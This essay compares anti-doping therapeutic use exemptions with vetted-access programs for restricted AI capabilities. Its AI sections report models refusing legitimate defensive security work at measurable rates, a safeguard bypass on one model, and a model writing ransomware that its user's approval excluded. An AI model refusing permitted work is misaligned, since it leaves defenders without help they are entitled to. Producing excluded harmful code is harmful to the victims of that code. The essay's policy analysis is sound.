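# Need-based exemptions for access to restricted AI capabilities: lessons from anti-doping

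## What is a need-based exemption?

Elite sport and the AI industry both forbid things that some people have good reason to use, and both have procedures for granting those people exemptions. An athlete with diabetes, for example, has to inject insulin, which elite sport bans. The Sport Integrity Commission's *Therapeutic Use Exemptions*, a guide for athletes in New Zealand, gives diabetes and asthma as ordinary conditions whose treatment can break the rules. Athletes with such conditions can apply for a therapeutic use exemption (TUE), which is permission to use a banned substance or method to treat a medical condition.

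Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computer systems before criminals do, face a similar problem. Part of their job is writing exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw in software. An AI model may refuse to write one even when the client has given signed authorization. *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page from the AI developer Anthropic, lists authorized penetration tests among the work that the company's Claude models may block, and invites testers to apply for looser restrictions. The block can also affect mundane requests. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes one in April 2026, when Helton asked Claude to look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options of git, a tool programmers use to track changes to their code. The error message pointed to an application form,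 and Anthropic approved Helton's application a few days later.

A need-based exemption, such as the one the diabetic athlete seeks, has four parts: a general ban, a named person, a proven need and a limited permission.

An exemption only makes sense if there is a general ban. In sport, that ban is also strict. Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), officials who find a banned substance in an athlete's sample do not have to show that the athlete meant to cheat, so illness alone is not a defense. An athlete may have a condition that meets the criteria for a therapeutic use exemption (TUE) but never have applied for one. If that athlete tests positive and does not qualify for a retroactive TUE, which is one applied for after using the drug, they will probably still get a two-month ban, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *The 2027 Code Companion for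 Athletes*.

A need-based exemption belongs to one applicant. According to World Archery's *Therapeutic use exemptions*, anti-doping bodies issue a TUE to a specific athlete for a specific substance and use, so a teammate with the same illness has to apply separately. AI applicants are often organizations, which makes it harder to tie the exemption to a named person, but someone still signs on the organization's behalf.

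An athlete proves need with a medical file containing a history, the original diagnosis and the test results. A panel of physicians, the TUE committee, reads the file and decides whether to grant an exemption. The athlete's certificate names the drug, sets terms for its use and gives an expiry date, and a change of dose can require a new application. These limits only work if someone enforces them. Anthropic's approval of Helton covered dual-use security work and excluded ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands money to unlock them, but Claude still wrote ransomware for Helton.

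### Who is who in anti-doping

WADA writes the anti-doping rules in its Code, which sports bodies first adopted in 2003. The newest version takes effect on January 1, 2027. WADA also publishes the Prohibited List of banned substances and methods at least once a year. It can list a substance that meets any two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it can endanger the athlete's health, or its use violates what the Code calls the spirit of sport. Anti-doping organizations test athletes and grant exemptions. They include national agencies, the international federations that govern each sport, and the organizers of major events such as the Olympic Games. National-level athletes apply for exemptions to their national agency, and international-level athletes apply to their federation. WADA may review any exemption decision and reverses those that do not meet its criteria. Final appeals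 in international cases go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). CAS's *The Court* describes it as an independent tribunal. It opened in Lausanne, Switzerland, in 1984 and registers about 900 cases a year, ranging from doping to employment disputes.

### Why an AI model refuses honest people

Where anti-doping has a Prohibited List, AI has a gray area of dual-use requests, meaning requests useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security vulnerabilities. The request may come from the programmer who wants to fix them or from an intruder taking the first step of a breach. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example from biology, the question of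 which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher would normally ask this, but so could someone who has broken up a question about helping a virus evade the immune system into harmless-looking parts.

Developers respond with safeguards, technical measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Some are trained into the model itself, so that it declines certain requests. Others are separate from the model, such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and flag those in a restricted category. After a flag, the user may get a refusal, or the system may send the request to a less capable model, which is known as fallback. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic sent flagged security requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

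A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate, but the three models tested refused 12.2% of them. They refused far more often for some of the most useful work, such as analyzing malicious software (34.3%) and hardening a system against attack (43.8%). I would not rely on the exact figures, because the models date from 2024 and the count includes vague, unhelpful answers as well as outright refusals.

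The models refused more often when the students explained themselves. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in a sanctioned competition, against 11.6% of prompts that did not. The explanation itself seems to have caused some of these refusals, though students may also have explained themselves more often when a request was more sensitive. When the researchers reworded the refused prompts to remove the explanation, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them.

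Claims in a chat can mislead in the other direction too. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests that asked for identical actions and differed only in their opening lines. All three models refused one and carried out the other. In both studies, the models had only the user's own words to judge by, and any user can make false claims. This is the basic case for vetted access, in which a developer checks users outside the conversation and then loosens the safeguards for those it approves.

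### Identity checks, licenses and narrower bans

Checking users can mean several things, and most of them do not involve need.

An identity check establishes who somebody is but reveals little about why they want access, since a criminal can hold a valid passport. Helton compares Anthropic's program to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to attach a real identity to every account. Wybitul says existing online services cost under $2 per user, and sees the checks as useful mainly for deterrence and for leaving investigators a trail if something goes wrong.

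A license goes further by giving a qualified person standing permission. For a driver's license, the state tests whether you can drive, and afterwards nobody asks the reason for each trip. Similarly, under Wybitul's proposal for high-risk biology, a user with the right government certification for handling dangerous pathogens would get answers in that category, whatever the project.

Someone can have a need without being qualified, and the reverse is also true. The diabetic athlete has no qualifications and needs none, because the illness is enough. A penetration tester between contracts is fully qualified but has no current job that requires an exploit. A license would still cover the tester, but a strict need-based exemption would have ended with the last contract.

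Real programs mix these kinds of evidence. An in-house team that wants Anthropic's permission for offensive testing must verify the organization's identity and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems authorizes each test in advance. It can also offer its members' professional certifications as evidence of skill. The authorization comes closest to proof of need, but it shows only that the job is real, not that the job requires this model. A TUE committee would also consider whether there was an alternative, because it must be satisfied that no permitted treatment would do.

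Rule-makers can also narrow the ban for everyone. Cannabis contains both THC and cannabidiol (CBD), which does not intoxicate. Sport Integrity Australia, the country's national anti-doping agency, notes that WADA took CBD off its list as of 2018 while THC remained banned in competition. After that, athletes no longer needed an exemption for pure CBD, and committees no longer had to review applications for it. An individual athlete cannot bring about such a change by challenging the list, because the Code makes WADA's decisions on what to ban final, so the athlete has to seek an exemption instead. The AI equivalent of narrowing the ban is to adjust a classifier so that it stops flagging some class of harmless requests. This helps every user, including those who would never have applied for an exemption.

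Some AI developers already use the language of need. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the application form for one of its programs, states that the company's checks help it distinguish credible users from "actors without a legitimate scientific need." Applicants must provide a verifiable identity, an institutional affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and the terms limit customers to the uses in their approved applications. The test of need is lighter, because the published requirements include a suitable purpose but not evidence that the work would fail without the restricted help. Whether developers should require such evidence is an open question, and a practical one because some are already processing applications.

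### Two kinds of error

Any exemption system can mistakenly refuse honest applicants or approve dishonest ones. In sport, an honest athlete who is refused has to choose between treatment and competition, while a dishonest athlete who is approved competes with a drug that rivals may not use. In AI, a wrong refusal leaves a defender without help, possibly during an attack, and a wrong approval gives that help to an attacker.

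Lowering one error tends to raise the other, because reviewers can't observe honesty directly. They rely on evidence that honest and dishonest applicants can both produce, though at different rates. Suppose 950 honest and 50 dishonest people apply (the numbers are invented). The reviewers ask for one document, which 90% of the honest applicants can supply and 30% of the dishonest ones can fake. They turn away 95 honest people and admit 15 dishonest ones. If they also require a second document, 80% of the honest applicants and 10% of the dishonest ones get through. The reviewers then admit 5 dishonest applicants, 10 fewer than before, but turn away 190 honest ones, 95 more than before.

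Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, and averages can mislead here. Linder and colleagues point out that the benefits of a security model are spread over many legitimate users, while a small fraction of cyberattacks does a disproportionate share of the damage. The second document seems worth annoying 95 professionals if one of those 15 would otherwise have shut down a hospital, but it was a mistake if the worst any of them could do is something a search engine would have helped with anyway.

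The same arithmetic applies to classifiers, and Anthropic has been unusually open about its own choice. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and the US government put the model under export controls for two and a half weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin," and had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but, by the company's own account, raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. That drawback seems large given how little the technique had exposed, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. The security firm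 Luta Security welcomed the model's return but objected that the change would make defenders move more slowly than their attackers.

Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence. If the reviewers in the example could ask for a document that nearly all honest applicants have and almost nobody can fake, they would not face the same choice. This is Wybitul's argument for verifying users. Where a model would have refused a request anyway, offering verification can only help honest users, who are free to decline it, and safety need not suffer as long as the check is hard to cheat. The argument is weaker for requests that models currently answer, because a new check burdens people who had no burden before. Wybitul thinks this burden would often be tolerable, and estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.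 But the burden would fall unevenly, because the kind of certifications Wybitul has in mind do not exist in every country. A legitimate researcher who cannot get one would still be shut out unless the developer reviewed such cases manually, as Wybitul recommends.

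## How does an athlete get a therapeutic use exemption?

An athlete gets an exemption by proving four things to a panel of doctors, normally before taking the drug. The rules are in WADA's *International Standard for Therapeutic Use Exemptions* (2025), which replaces the 2023 version on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Global Sports Advocates, an existing exemption that was properly granted stays valid until it expires, and renewals considered from January 1, 2027 on will generally fall under the new rules.

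### The four criteria

A committee may grant an exemption only if all of the following are true:

1. The athlete has a diagnosed medical condition, supported by clinical evidence.
2. The banned drug or method is an indicated treatment for that condition, meaning one that medical practice recognizes for it, and there is no reasonable permitted alternative.
3. The treatment will not improve performance beyond what a return to the athlete's normal health would bring.
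4. The need for the treatment does not result, even partly, from earlier use of a banned substance without an exemption.

The burden of proof is on the athlete, who must show that each criterion is more likely met than not, a standard known as the balance of probabilities. Strong evidence on one criterion can't make up for weak evidence on another, so an athlete who certainly meets three of the four criteria but is only 40% likely to meet the last should not get an exemption.

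The diagnosis requirement excludes athletes who want a drug because they feel run-down but have no diagnosed condition. WADA has loosened this criterion over time. In 2009, athletes had to show that going without the drug would significantly impair their health. In the 2023 version, they had to show that they needed the drug to treat a diagnosed condition. From 2027, the criterion requires only the diagnosis, and committees will decide whether the athlete needs that particular drug when they consider alternatives. WADA describes the change in its *2027 World Anti Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* as putting the criteria in a more logical order, so committees may not decide many cases differently.

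Rivals should not have to accept an athlete's use of a banned drug if a reasonable permitted alternative would work. To show that an alternative is not reasonable, the athlete's doctor can cite treatment guidelines, side effects, medical practice in that country or difficulty obtaining the permitted drug. The athlete does not always have to try the alternative first and show that it failed. The proof a committee expects depends on the illness. For high blood pressure, which several permitted drugs can treat, WADA's *Cardiovascular Conditions* (2015), a guide for committees, called for evidence of a sustained trial of permitted drugs. The doctor, not the committee, judges whether the banned drug is the best or safest treatment.

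The enhancement criterion protects the other competitors. It can't rule out all improvement, because any treatment that works makes a sick athlete perform better. WADA therefore allows treatment to return athletes to the health they would have without the condition, but not to take them above it. This is sensible in principle but can be very hard to apply, because nobody can measure how well a sick athlete would perform if healthy.

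The criterion on earlier use stops athletes from creating their own need. Anabolic steroids, for example, can shut down the body's production of testosterone. Without this rule, a doper who had damaged their hormone system could ask for testosterone as medicine.

### An ordinary application

Suppose a national-level rower collapses in March 2027, and a hospital diagnoses type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body stops making insulin. Her doctors start insulin injections that day. Insulin is a banned substance and she does not have permission to use it, but she may apply for an exemption afterwards because the treatment was urgent.

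An athlete applies to her national anti-doping agency, which must publish the form and instructions on its website. WADA does not let athletes ask more than one organization for the same drug and condition, so she can't try several committees to find a lenient one. Her doctor signs the form, and she attaches her medical file. She pays any costs herself. If something is missing, the agency sends the application back, and the time limit for a decision does not start until the application is complete.

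The agency passes the file to its TUE committee. WADA's standards recommend but don't require that the committee include at least three physicians who have experience treating athletes. Every member must make declarations about conflicts of interest and confidentiality. From 2027 a physician must also chair the committee, which the 2023 version of the standards only recommended. The members can consult a specialist. They try to reach consensus, vote if they can't, and usually have to decide within 21 days.

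The rower's case is easy. The hospital records establish the diagnosis, no permitted drug can replace insulin, the injections replace what her body no longer makes, and nothing suggests that earlier doping caused the disease. The committee grants two exemptions together because a retroactive exemption never covers future treatment. One is retroactive and covers the injections since March. The other covers her treatment from the day of the decision onward.

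Her certificate sets the dose, how often she takes the drug and how she takes it. When doses vary, as with insulin, WADA advises committees to approve a range or an upper limit. This matters more now that athletes must report any different dose. The 2023 rules required them to report only a "materially" different one, but WADA deleted that word as too subjective. If the rower's dose goes above the limit, she must contact the agency, which decides whether she needs a new exemption. If she takes more without contacting the agency, her certificate will not protect her from a doping charge.

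If the committee had refused, it would have had to give its reasons in writing and tell her how to challenge the decision. Either way, the agency must promptly report the decision to ADAMS, WADA's database. For an approval, it also uploads the application form and the medical file. The file can stay in its original language, but the agency must add a summary in English or French that clearly establishes the diagnosis. Only WADA, her national agency, her international federation and the organizer of an event she wants to enter can see the medical file. Until now, organizations could use what an athlete submitted only to judge the application and investigate possible violations. From 2027 they can also use it to evaluate the exemption program and look for trends, which WADA hopes will help detect misuse early.

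The agency that granted the exemption must also check that she follows any conditions on it, a duty that the 2023 version did not clearly assign to anyone. Her committee can withdraw the exemption if she does not comply. From 2027, it can also withdraw the exemption if her circumstances change and she no longer meets the criteria.

Although type 1 diabetes lasts for life, her exemption will expire in 2037 at the latest, because the new rules cap every exemption at ten years. The old rules set no maximum. The exemption ends automatically, and she has to apply for a new one well before then. If she tests positive shortly after it expires, officials must first consider whether the result could have come from insulin she took while it was valid. If so, she has not broken the rules.

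### Applying after taking the drug

Athletes normally need permission first, and the reason is simple. If anyone could apply after a positive test, there would be little point in applying before one. WADA allows retroactive applications in five situations:

- The athlete needed emergency or urgent treatment.
- The athlete could not get an exemption before using the drug, because of a lack of time or opportunity or because of exceptional circumstances.
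- The national agency does not take advance applications from the athlete's sport, which it may do for sports that it gives a low priority in testing.
- The athlete competes below national level and an organization decided to test them anyway.
- The athlete took, outside competition, a drug that WADA bans only in competition. (Traces may remain in the body on the day of the event.)

The committee will consider an application from an athlete in one of these situations, but it applies the same four criteria as it would to an advance application. WADA therefore strongly advises athletes in the last three groups to keep a medical file ready.

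For 2027, WADA rewrote the rule on lack of time to make it less restrictive. Under the old wording, the obstacle had to have prevented the athlete from applying until officials took the sample. Under the new wording, it has to have prevented the athlete from getting an exemption before using the drug. An athlete might have no time to apply before starting a treatment, then forget to apply and be tested two months later. The old wording seems to exclude this athlete, who had two months to apply, while the new wording seems to allow the application.

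An athlete may also get an exemption if refusing it would be "manifestly unfair" given the purpose of the anti-doping rules. This is the only route that does not require meeting all four criteria, although meeting them counts in the athlete's favor. Other considerations include why the athlete did not apply in advance, how experienced they are, what anti-doping education they have had, whether they declared the drug when they gave the sample, and whether an earlier exemption had recently run out. For national-level and international-level athletes, the organization needs WADA's approval to grant the exemption, and WADA has absolute discretion to refuse. For everyone else, the organization can decide alone, but WADA can reverse the decision at any time. Nobody can appeal the result. That is harsh on the athlete, but conditions this open-ended would otherwise attract athletes who had failed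 to meet the ordinary ones.

### Recognition, review and appeal

An exemption from a national agency is valid for national-level competition, even when another country's agency does the testing. The new rules differ most from the old ones on international competition. Under the 2023 version, the rower would have had to submit her exemption to her federation for recognition when she joined the international circuit, unless the federation had announced that it accepted such decisions automatically. From 2027, recognition is automatic by default. Federations and event organizers can ask WADA for an exception, for instance to keep reviewing exemptions for particular drugs. Without one, they must accept any exemption that the national agency has properly reported, and they can't reopen it.

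This saves athletes a second application. It also means that a careless decision by one national committee now applies worldwide, and that WADA is more responsible for catching mistakes.

WADA must review a federation's refusal to recognize a national exemption if the athlete or the national agency refers it within 21 days. It must also review a federation's own grant of an exemption if the athlete's national agency refers it by the same deadline. WADA can choose whether to review other decisions. It can make the organization that got a decision wrong pay for the review.

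A review can overturn a refusal as well as a grant. Cancelling an ordinary exemption affects only the future, so the athlete keeps any results from before WADA's notice. This seems fair, since the athlete was relying on official permission. Cancelling a retroactive exemption also applies to the past, so the doping case against the athlete starts again.

The route of appeal depends on who made the decision:

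| Decision | Who can appeal | Where |
|---|---|---|
| A national agency refuses an exemption | The athlete | A national appeal body |
| An international federation makes any exemption decision and WADA does not reverse it | The athlete or the national agency | Court of Arbitration for Sport |
| WADA reverses a decision | The athlete, the national agency or the federation | Court of Arbitration for Sport |
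| A major event organizer refuses to grant or recognize an exemption | The athlete | An independent body appointed by the organizer |
| Any decision on the "manifestly unfair" route | Nobody | None |

### When the medicine is also an advantage

The diabetic rower has an easy case because her medicine does not seem to give her anything a healthy rower lacks. Beta-blockers are a harder case. Doctors prescribe them to protect damaged or unstable hearts, but the drugs can also reduce trembling in the hands. WADA bans them only in certain sports, which in 2015 included archery, darts, golf and shooting, so a shooter with heart disease needs an exemption to take them but a runner does not.

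Robert Berger, a paraplegic shooter from New Zealand, had two heart attacks within about three months and then bypass surgery. He took the beta-blocker metoprolol, and everyone involved agreed that stopping it would endanger his life. The International Paralympic Committee gave him a temporary exemption in 2007 but later refused him a full one. A WADA committee upheld the refusal in 2009, and Berger appealed. The Court of Arbitration for Sport decided the appeal in March 2010, in *CAS 2009/A/1948 Appeal by Mr Robert Berger v World Anti-Doping Authority*.

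WADA's committee accepted that Berger met three of the criteria, so the only dispute was over whether his beta-blocker enhanced his performance. His doctors reasoned that beta-blockers help shooters by slowing the heart. They had him wear a heart monitor for 24 hours while on the drug, and it recorded a fairly normal 63 to 112 beats per minute. They argued that if the drug was not slowing his heart much, it could not be helping him shoot.

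WADA relied partly on a 1986 experiment at the University of Copenhagen in which 33 marksmen shot on metoprolol and on a placebo, and neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. The marksmen scored better on metoprolol, but the improvement did not correlate with the changes in heart rate, and the researchers suspected that steadier hands explained it. Robert Doughty, a cardiologist on Berger's side, objected that the study had not shown this and that its subjects were healthy, so their results might not apply to a man with serious heart disease.

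Doughty's objections were reasonable, but Berger lost. The heart monitor had no bearing on hand tremor, and Doughty himself said there was no clear way to measure a beta-blocker's effect on tremor in an individual patient. Because Berger had the burden of proof, the panel held this gap in the evidence against him.

Berger did win a ruling that an athlete who proves they meet all four criteria is entitled to the exemption. WADA had argued that a committee could still refuse. The panel disagreed, because the list of criteria would be pointless if committees could add their own reasons for refusal.

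Doctors found that Nadine Ungerank, a teenage rifle shooter from Austria, had long QT syndrome, a genetic disorder of the heart's electrical activity that can cause sudden death. In March 2011 she began taking the beta-blocker atenolol, with an exemption from the Austrian anti-doping agency. In February 2013 she won a European title with a higher score than the winner of the senior women's event, but she tested positive. Her national exemption did not count because she had never got one from the International Shooting Sport Federation, which took away her medal and her record and banned her for three months. From 2027, automatic recognition of national exemptions would normally protect an athlete in her position, unless WADA had granted the federation an exception for beta-blockers.

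Ungerank then applied to the federation, which refused her, and asked WADA for a review. This time WADA's committee sided with the athlete and granted her a four-year exemption. It put the risk of sudden death over the first 40 years of life at 12 to 13% for untreated patients and about 1% for patients on beta-blockers, and called it unethical to withhold the drug. It also examined the research on beta-blockers and shooting, including the Copenhagen study, and found it weak. The studies were at least 27 years old, had between 6 and 33 subjects, all healthy, and gave conflicting results. None had tested atenolol. With no good evidence that the drug helped shooters in general, the committee saw no evidence that it helped Ungerank.

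The federation appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport and won (*CAS 2013/A/3437 International Shooting Sport Federation (ISSF) v. WADA*, 2014). Two other treatments existed, an operation on the nerves to the heart and an implanted defibrillator, but the panel agreed with Ungerank that an athlete does not have to accept a treatment that is riskier and no more effective in order to compete. It disagreed with WADA's committee about performance enhancement. Both sides' experts accepted that beta-blockers help some shooters and not others, and WADA had kept them on the Prohibited List, so Ungerank had to show that they would not improve her shooting.

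She had little evidence for this. Her average air rifle score was 378 in 2009, 388 in 2010, 391 in early 2011 before she started atenolol, and 394 over the rest of that year. The improvement could reflect age, coaching, better equipment or the drug, and the panel found no way to separate their effects. It accepted that nobody could ask her to stop taking atenolol and shoot on a placebo, since that might kill her. But she still had to provide sufficient evidence, even though she could not safely have produced more.

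WADA's committee and the court disagreed less about the science than about who should get the benefit of the doubt when the science is unclear. The committee favored the patient, and the court favored her competitors. The court's reading fits the rules better, because the athlete has to prove every criterion. By the end, nobody seriously disputed the medical need in either case, but under the court's reading a proven need is not enough for an exemption in sport.

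The new rules would probably not have changed the outcome for either shooter. At the time of Ungerank's case, the standard of proof was unsettled, and the federation argued for a stricter one than the balance of probabilities. The panel ruled against her without having to choose between the two, and recommended that WADA settle the point. The rules now specify the balance of probabilities, which is easier for athletes to meet, but they still have to meet it on the question of performance enhancement.

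In its 2015 guide, WADA warned athletes in precision sports about both rulings and suggested ways they might prove their case, such as systematic physiological measurements or comparison tests. Andrew Pipe, one of WADA's experts, had told the court that a record of Ungerank's heartbeat from before she started atenolol could have been important, though it might have shown nothing about tremor. Athletes would need to collect that kind of evidence before starting treatment, but someone who has just learned that their heart could stop without warning has good reason not to delay treatment.

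## How have therapeutic exemptions been abused?

Sports officials have worried since at least 1979 that athletes would use medical certificates as cover for doping. The best-known cases since then show four weaknesses in how officials judge medical claims. They have accepted a medical excuse that a doctor wrote after a positive test, checked an athlete's diagnosis without establishing why the athlete took the drug, let one doctor decide alone, and granted exemptions for a condition that earlier doping can cause.

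The evidence of cheating varies a lot. The cyclist Lance Armstrong confessed. Bradley Wiggins, also a cyclist, denies misusing his exemptions, and the British politicians who concluded otherwise accepted that his use of them had not violated WADA's Code. WADA found nothing wrong with the exemption of another cyclist, Chris Froome, though the procedure behind it was poor. In mixed martial arts, there is a lot of suspicion about testosterone exemptions but little proof against any particular fighter.

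### A prescription written after the test

Corticosteroids reduce inflammation and pain, and some endurance athletes take them to lose weight without losing power. In 1999 cycling's world governing body, the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), banned them except in certain forms, such as skin creams and inhalers, which a rider could justify with a prescription. Riders had to list their medicines on a form when they gave a sample. If a rider left a banned drug off the form and tested positive for it, the UCI's rules required a penalty even if he produced a medical certificate later.

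At the start of the Tour de France that July, the UCI told teams that it would begin testing for corticosteroids. Four of Armstrong's 15 samples contained them. His form from July 4 listed no medicines. He then produced a prescription for a corticosteroid cream, the UCI took no action, and he won the race.

USADA, the US Anti-Doping Agency, explained where the prescription came from in its 2012 decision against Armstrong. Emma O'Reilly, who worked for his team, testified that while she was giving him a massage, he and team officials agreed that the team doctor would backdate a prescription for a cream to treat a saddle sore. She understood from Armstrong that the drug had really come from an injection a few weeks before the Tour. His teammate Tyler Hamilton also testified that the saddle-sore story was false, and remembered the doctor repeating "¡Qué lío!" ("What a mess!"). Armstrong admitted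 the backdating in a television interview in January 2013.

All Armstrong had to show was a prescription, and UCI officials had grounds to doubt it without any medical investigation. They could have compared it with his form, on which he had declared nothing. It was also oddly worded for a prescription, describing in the past tense what he had used on July 2 and 3.

The UCI seems to have been more lenient than gullible. All 26 riders who tested positive for corticosteroids at that Tour supplied certificates, and the UCI accepted every one. A few months earlier its president, Hein Verbruggen, had defended the same practice in the case of Laurent Brochard. Brochard, a French rider, had won the 1997 world championship, tested positive for the anesthetic lidocaine and supplied a backdated certificate. Verbruggen asked what difference it made whether the certificate came before or after the test.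 The timing matters because a rider who can get a certificate afterwards needs to find a doctor only if he tests positive.

The UCI's lawyer argued at the time that officials should not punish a rider for an excusable lapse of memory. That concern is reasonable, but the UCI could have changed its rule instead of ignoring it. An article on verbruggen.ch, the former president's website, denies that the backdating was apparent in 1999 and notes that the French anti-doping authority also decided that Armstrong had committed no offense. Even if the article is right about the date, the UCI did not need to spot the forgery, because under its own rule the empty form was enough to punish Armstrong.

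A urine sample can't show when a doctor wrote a prescription, so no laboratory could have exposed the lie. The case depended on testimony from people who had been in the room, and an official decision based on it took 13 years. By then sports bodies had long since adopted WADA's Code, so this rule did not need to change in response to the scandal. Today a rider in Armstrong's position would have to apply for a retroactive exemption, and a prescription alone would not be enough.

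### A real illness and a disputed purpose

Bradley Wiggins won the 2012 Tour de France for Team Sky, a British team that had set out to win without doping. He had exemptions for triamcinolone, a powerful corticosteroid, before that race, the 2011 Tour and the 2013 Giro d'Italia. The stated reason was asthma and allergies. The public learned of the exemptions in September 2016, when hackers published files they had stolen from WADA. A committee of British MPs then investigated the team's use of medicines and published its findings in *Combatting doping in sport* (2018).

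Wiggins had to meet an older version of the four criteria. His asthma diagnosis was plausible. The MPs heard that 30 to 40% of elite cyclists have asthma, compared with about 8% of the British population, and they did not conclude that he had invented his. The dispute was about the drug. Brian Lipworth, a professor at the Scottish Centre for Respiratory Research, said it would be "utterly bonkers" to prescribe drugs like triamcinolone for asthma when equally effective alternatives had less severe side effects. Another expert told the MPs that 70% of the British Olympic swimming team had asthma, and that all of them avoided banned treatments because their asthma was well managed.

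If these experts are right, the applications should probably have failed on the criterion about alternatives. But illness varies from patient to patient, so their remarks don't establish what Wiggins needed at the time of each application.

The reasons for suspicion are clearer. David Millar, a British cyclist who served a doping ban, has written that he used triamcinolone three times, once for a medical reason and twice to improve his performance. The drug made him the lightest he had been in his career, and he did not lose power. One doctor calculated that a rider who used corticosteroids to lose 4 kilograms in four weeks would gain 7% in power-to-weight ratio, which matters most on long climbs.

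Several people told the MPs that Team Sky had used the drug in this way. Shane Sutton, Wiggins's former coach, wrote that what Wiggins was doing was "unethical but not against the rules." An anonymous whistleblower who had been senior at the team believed the team used exemptions tactically, and said staff did not discuss how serious Wiggins's allergies were at their regular meetings about each rider. Another confidential source said Wiggins and a small group of teammates had used corticosteroids outside competition to get lean for the 2012 season. They would not have needed exemptions for this, because WADA banned the drugs only in competition.

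The MPs also tried to work out how often Wiggins had taken triamcinolone. Team Sky said its doctors had given riders fewer than ten doses between 2010 and 2013, and the team doctor, Richard Freeman, could recall treating only one rider with it. From this the MPs suggested that Wiggins might have had up to nine doses. That figure is unreliable because it depends on Freeman's memory and on the team's shared medical records. Team policy required Freeman to upload Wiggins's notes to those records, but he kept them on a laptop with no backup, and the laptop was stolen in 2014.

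The MPs said they believed the drug was used in 2012 to improve Wiggins's power-to-weight ratio and "not to treat medical need," but that this did not violate WADA's Code. DW's *British parliamentary doping report slams Wiggins, Sky* (2018) reports that both Wiggins and Team Sky rejected the criticism. The team said it "strongly" refuted the claim about performance, according to Cycling Weekly's *Combatting Doping in Sport report says Team Sky 'crossed an ethical line'*. It accepted responsibility for past mistakes in a statement quoted in Cyclingnews' *Select Committee's report darkens clouds over Team Sky and Brailsford*. The available evidence supports a serious suspicion of abuse in this case but does not prove it.

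Wiggins said in his defense that the drug only put him "back on a level playing field" with his rivals. This is close to what the rules allow, because a treatment may restore an athlete's normal health. Sutton said that if an athlete was 95% ready and had a small injury, the team would of course seek an exemption to get him to 100%. That could mean curing the injury or gaining an edge, and a doctor reading the file can't easily tell which. The MPs thought that those who assessed medical need had focused too much on peak condition and too little on ordinary health.

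None of the four criteria directly concerns motive. An athlete who really has asthma, and whose doctor can defend the choice of drug, may qualify even if he mainly wants the drug to lose weight. The approving doctor also saw one application at a time and had no routine way to learn what the rider took between races.

The MPs also looked into one possible violation. On June 12, 2011, the last day of a race in France, a coach delivered a medical package from Manchester to Freeman. Wiggins did not receive his first exemption until two weeks later, so an injection of triamcinolone that evening would have broken the rules. The team's manager said that the package contained Fluimucil, a permitted drug for clearing mucus. UK Anti-Doping, the national agency, could not confirm or refute this because nobody had kept proper records, and the MPs could not settle it either. Wiggins said he did not recall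 receiving any treatment after the race apart from the usual recovery packs.

The MPs asked WADA to ban corticosteroids completely. The Mouvement pour un cyclisme crédible, a group of cycling teams that did not include Team Sky, has a milder rule that requires riders to rest for at least eight days after a corticosteroid injection into a joint. This reduces the need to prove why a rider wanted the injection, because a rider in pain can still get treatment, while one seeking an advantage in the next day's race would have to miss it.

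### One doctor deciding alone

One doctor, Mario Zorzoli, approved all three of Wiggins's exemptions. (The MPs place him at WADA in their report, but he was an adviser to the UCI.) Another of Zorzoli's decisions led to the end of approval by a single doctor.

In April 2014 Chris Froome, also of Team Sky, missed a race because of a chest infection. On April 29 the UCI granted him an exemption for prednisolone, an oral corticosteroid, during the Tour de Romandie, which he won for the second year in a row. WADA's rules called for a TUE committee to review exemption requests, but the French newspaper Le Journal du Dimanche later revealed that Zorzoli had signed this one without sending Froome's medical file to a committee, as Cyclingnews' *UCI fast-tracked Froome TUE request at Tour de Romandie* recounts.

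There is no good evidence that Froome abused his exemption. The UCI said he had a documented medical history and that any rider with the same symptoms would have received a similar exemption. It also said that its committee had authorized Zorzoli to act alone in exceptional circumstances. WADA was satisfied that the decision followed its standard and declined to review it further, according to Cyclingnews' *WADA support Chris Froome TUE decision*.

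But nobody had checked Zorzoli's judgment before Froome raced, and UCI president Brian Cookson's son worked for Team Sky. The UCI said that Cookson had no involvement in exemptions and called any insinuation about his son unfounded. The UCI may well have been right, but its denial would have been easier to believe if three independent doctors had made the decision.

Within weeks the UCI announced that every exemption decision would go through its committee. Cookson said that nobody had cheated and that the aim was to avoid similar controversies and reassure fans, Cyclingnews reported in *All TUE requests will now pass through a committee, says UCI*. The UCI explained in 2018 that the reformed rules require a panel of three committee members to agree unanimously.

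Zorzoli, the official responsible for exemptions, apparently doubted some of them himself. Pat McQuaid, Cookson's predecessor, recalled him saying that some riders who hoped to win major races were taking corticosteroids on exemptions he did not think were genuine.

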